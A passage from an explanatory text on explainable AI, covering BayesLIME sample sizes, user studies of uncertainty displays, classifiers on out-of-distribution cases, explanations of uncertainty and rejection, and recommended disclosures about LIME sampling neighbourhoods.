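$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

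for 95% confidence and features that the sampler switches on or off with equal probability. Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted average squared error, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight, and $W$ is the margin allowed on either side of the coefficient. With 200 initial points, an error of 0.02, an average weight of 0.5 and a margin of 0.02, one would need about 1,340 more.

Slack and colleagues also ran a user study in which 31 participants tried to recognise handwritten digits after the researchers had hidden the parts that an explanation marked as most important. Participants failed 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME, which suggests that BayesLIME found parts that were slightly more informative. The participants never saw a range, so the study doesn't show whether one helps anyone decide how far to trust an explanation.

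An uncertainty score for the prediction itself doesn't always help either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts assessed nine classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. Six classifications were wrong, and the experts still agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses. But three of the six had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who relied on the score would have accepted them.

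In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested a display that marks areas without data. The display maps a whole dataset of handwritten digits, with one point per image. A point counts as uncertain if the classifier is unsure about the image or if someone could easily manipulate the image to fool the classifier. The background is dark blue where the method expects the classifier to be certain, light blue where it expects uncertainty, and white where there are no data to judge by. A few sample images appear beside the map.

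In the study, 100 of the 196 participants saw maps for two classifiers with the same stated accuracy. They rated each classifier on trustworthiness, reliability and similar qualities, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The classifier that the researchers had designed to be better averaged 2.91, and the other averaged 3.51.

People trusted the better classifier more, but its map also showed far less uncertainty. The study didn't include a classifier that was wrongly confident everywhere, which would have had an even more reassuring map. When Newen and colleagues asked what had influenced people most, 36 named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the individual images. The background seemed to be the most confusing part, so there is little sign that the white areas helped. People who saw the maps were also no more satisfied with the explanation than the 96 who saw only accuracy figures.

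### Relying on a model for unusual cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people use a model on cases unlike its training data. Two of their tasks were to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. For these, they trained classifiers only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and included younger ones in the test. In the third task, recognising a person's profession from a biography, the training data contained no biographies shorter than 281 characters. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten ordinary and ten unusual cases. The table shows the percentage of cases that the classifier and unaided people got right.

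| Task | Classifier, ordinary cases | Classifier, unusual cases | People, ordinary cases | People, unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of release | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the classifier about ten percentage points less often on unusual cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised where the classifier was more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell among participants who never saw its predictions, so it can't have fallen only because people read the predictions or explanations critically.

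Some participants could change a defendant's features and watch the prediction change, which let them explore unusual inputs. In the tasks about defendants, they found this more useful than a fixed display, but they agreed with wrong predictions just as often.

Poor sampling can't explain this result, because the classifiers were linear and the explanations could use the classifiers' exact coefficients. Those coefficients were the same for a 19-year-old as for a 40-year-old, and they didn't show that the training data contained nobody as young as 19. A perfectly faithful local explanation can therefore omit what matters most for judging an unusual case, which is whether the training data included similar cases.

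### Explaining why a classifier is unsure

An explanation can also show which features raise or lower a classifier's certainty. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, fit LIME's surrogate to the classifier's certainty instead of the probability of a class. In one example, a classifier that predicted reoffending had fairly high certainty in its prediction for a man with 21 previous offences. According to the explanation, having more than 20 offences raised the certainty and being male lowered it slightly.

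They demonstrate the method on a logistic regression, using four groups of points at the corners of a square, with labels for only two opposite corners. The method explains the classifier's uncertainty near the unlabelled groups. However, these groups lie on the line halfway between the labelled ones, where a logistic regression would be unsure anyway. If they lay far beyond one of the labelled groups, the classifier would be very confident about them despite having no labelled data there. An explanation of certainty can reveal a sparse region only if the classifier is less certain in it.

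Phillips and colleagues also use certainty to compare groups of people. If a classifier is certain about 45% of one group and 60% of everyone else, they calculate an uncertainty bias of $1 - 0.45/0.60 = 0.25$ for that group. In data on reoffending, a considerable bias remained for Black people even after the classifier had received 2,000 more labelled records, chosen because it was uncertain about them. Like gaps in fidelity between groups, this bias would not show up in an overall average.

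Some classifiers have a reject option, which means they make no prediction when their certainty is too low and leave the case to a person. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) proposes explaining a rejection by sampling points around the instance, recording which of them the classifier also rejects, and fitting a small decision tree to the results. For the bank, the tree might show that the classifier makes no prediction for applicants under 21 who earn more than €100,000. This would be more useful to a loan officer than an explanation of a prediction too uncertain to rely on.

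Artelt and colleagues added noise to 30% of the features and explained the resulting refusals. The tree used only 18% to 58% of the altered features, depending on the data and the classifier. Finding all of them may have been impossible, because some may not have contributed to the refusal. For a random forest on breast-cancer data, the tree correctly reproduced every refusal but found only 18% of the altered features, so agreement with the decision is weak evidence that the reasons are right. Artelt and colleagues ran no user study and note that one is needed.

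The method also depends on how the classifier measures certainty. Artelt and colleagues compare its probabilities for the new case with those for a separate set of real records. A classifier that gives a probability of 0.99 for an applicant far from any real record would therefore still make a prediction. A reject option could catch cases in sparse regions by using their distance to real records instead.

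### What to disclose about the neighbourhood

Anyone who publishes an explanation should state which inputs it is meant to describe and which sampling rule and weights produced it. Burger recommends choosing these inputs before testing anything. The sampling rule matters because switching from resampled neighbours to LIME's own sampler changed the top feature for 90% of people.

The number of real records nearby and any obvious gaps are just as important. The coefficients in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not reveal that young defendants were missing from the training data. Newen and colleagues' participants found background colours confusing, so a plain sentence such as "we have lent to only three people of your age and income" may work better than a map. If the bank knows what happened to similar customers, it can add how often the classifier was right about them and how often the most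 common answer would have been right. Correll and colleagues' model shows why this comparison is necessary.

An auditor also needs to know how many points break a rule or look unusual, and how many real records would look unusual by the same test. Surrogate outputs below 0 or above 1 can also be a warning, because no probability can take those values. When Burger tested LIME's sampler on real neighbours, 18% of the surrogate's outputs were outside this range, compared with 3.6% when the points were resampled neighbours. Counting these outputs requires no further queries to the classifier.

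An explanation should show the surrogate's output for the instance next to the classifier's, so that readers can see a large error where it matters most. Patel's experiment with rounded ages showed that a single fit score is not enough. Any ranges like BayesLIME's should come with a note that they cover random variation but not the choice of neighbourhood.

Burger advises against merging these measures into one score, because their relative importance depends on the application. Not everyone should be shown all of them, because Correll and colleagues found that additional accurate details made people trust a discriminatory model more. It seems that no one has tested whether disclosing the neighbourhood improves people's judgement. The refused applicant may only need to know how many similar customers the bank has on file and how often the classifier was right about them.
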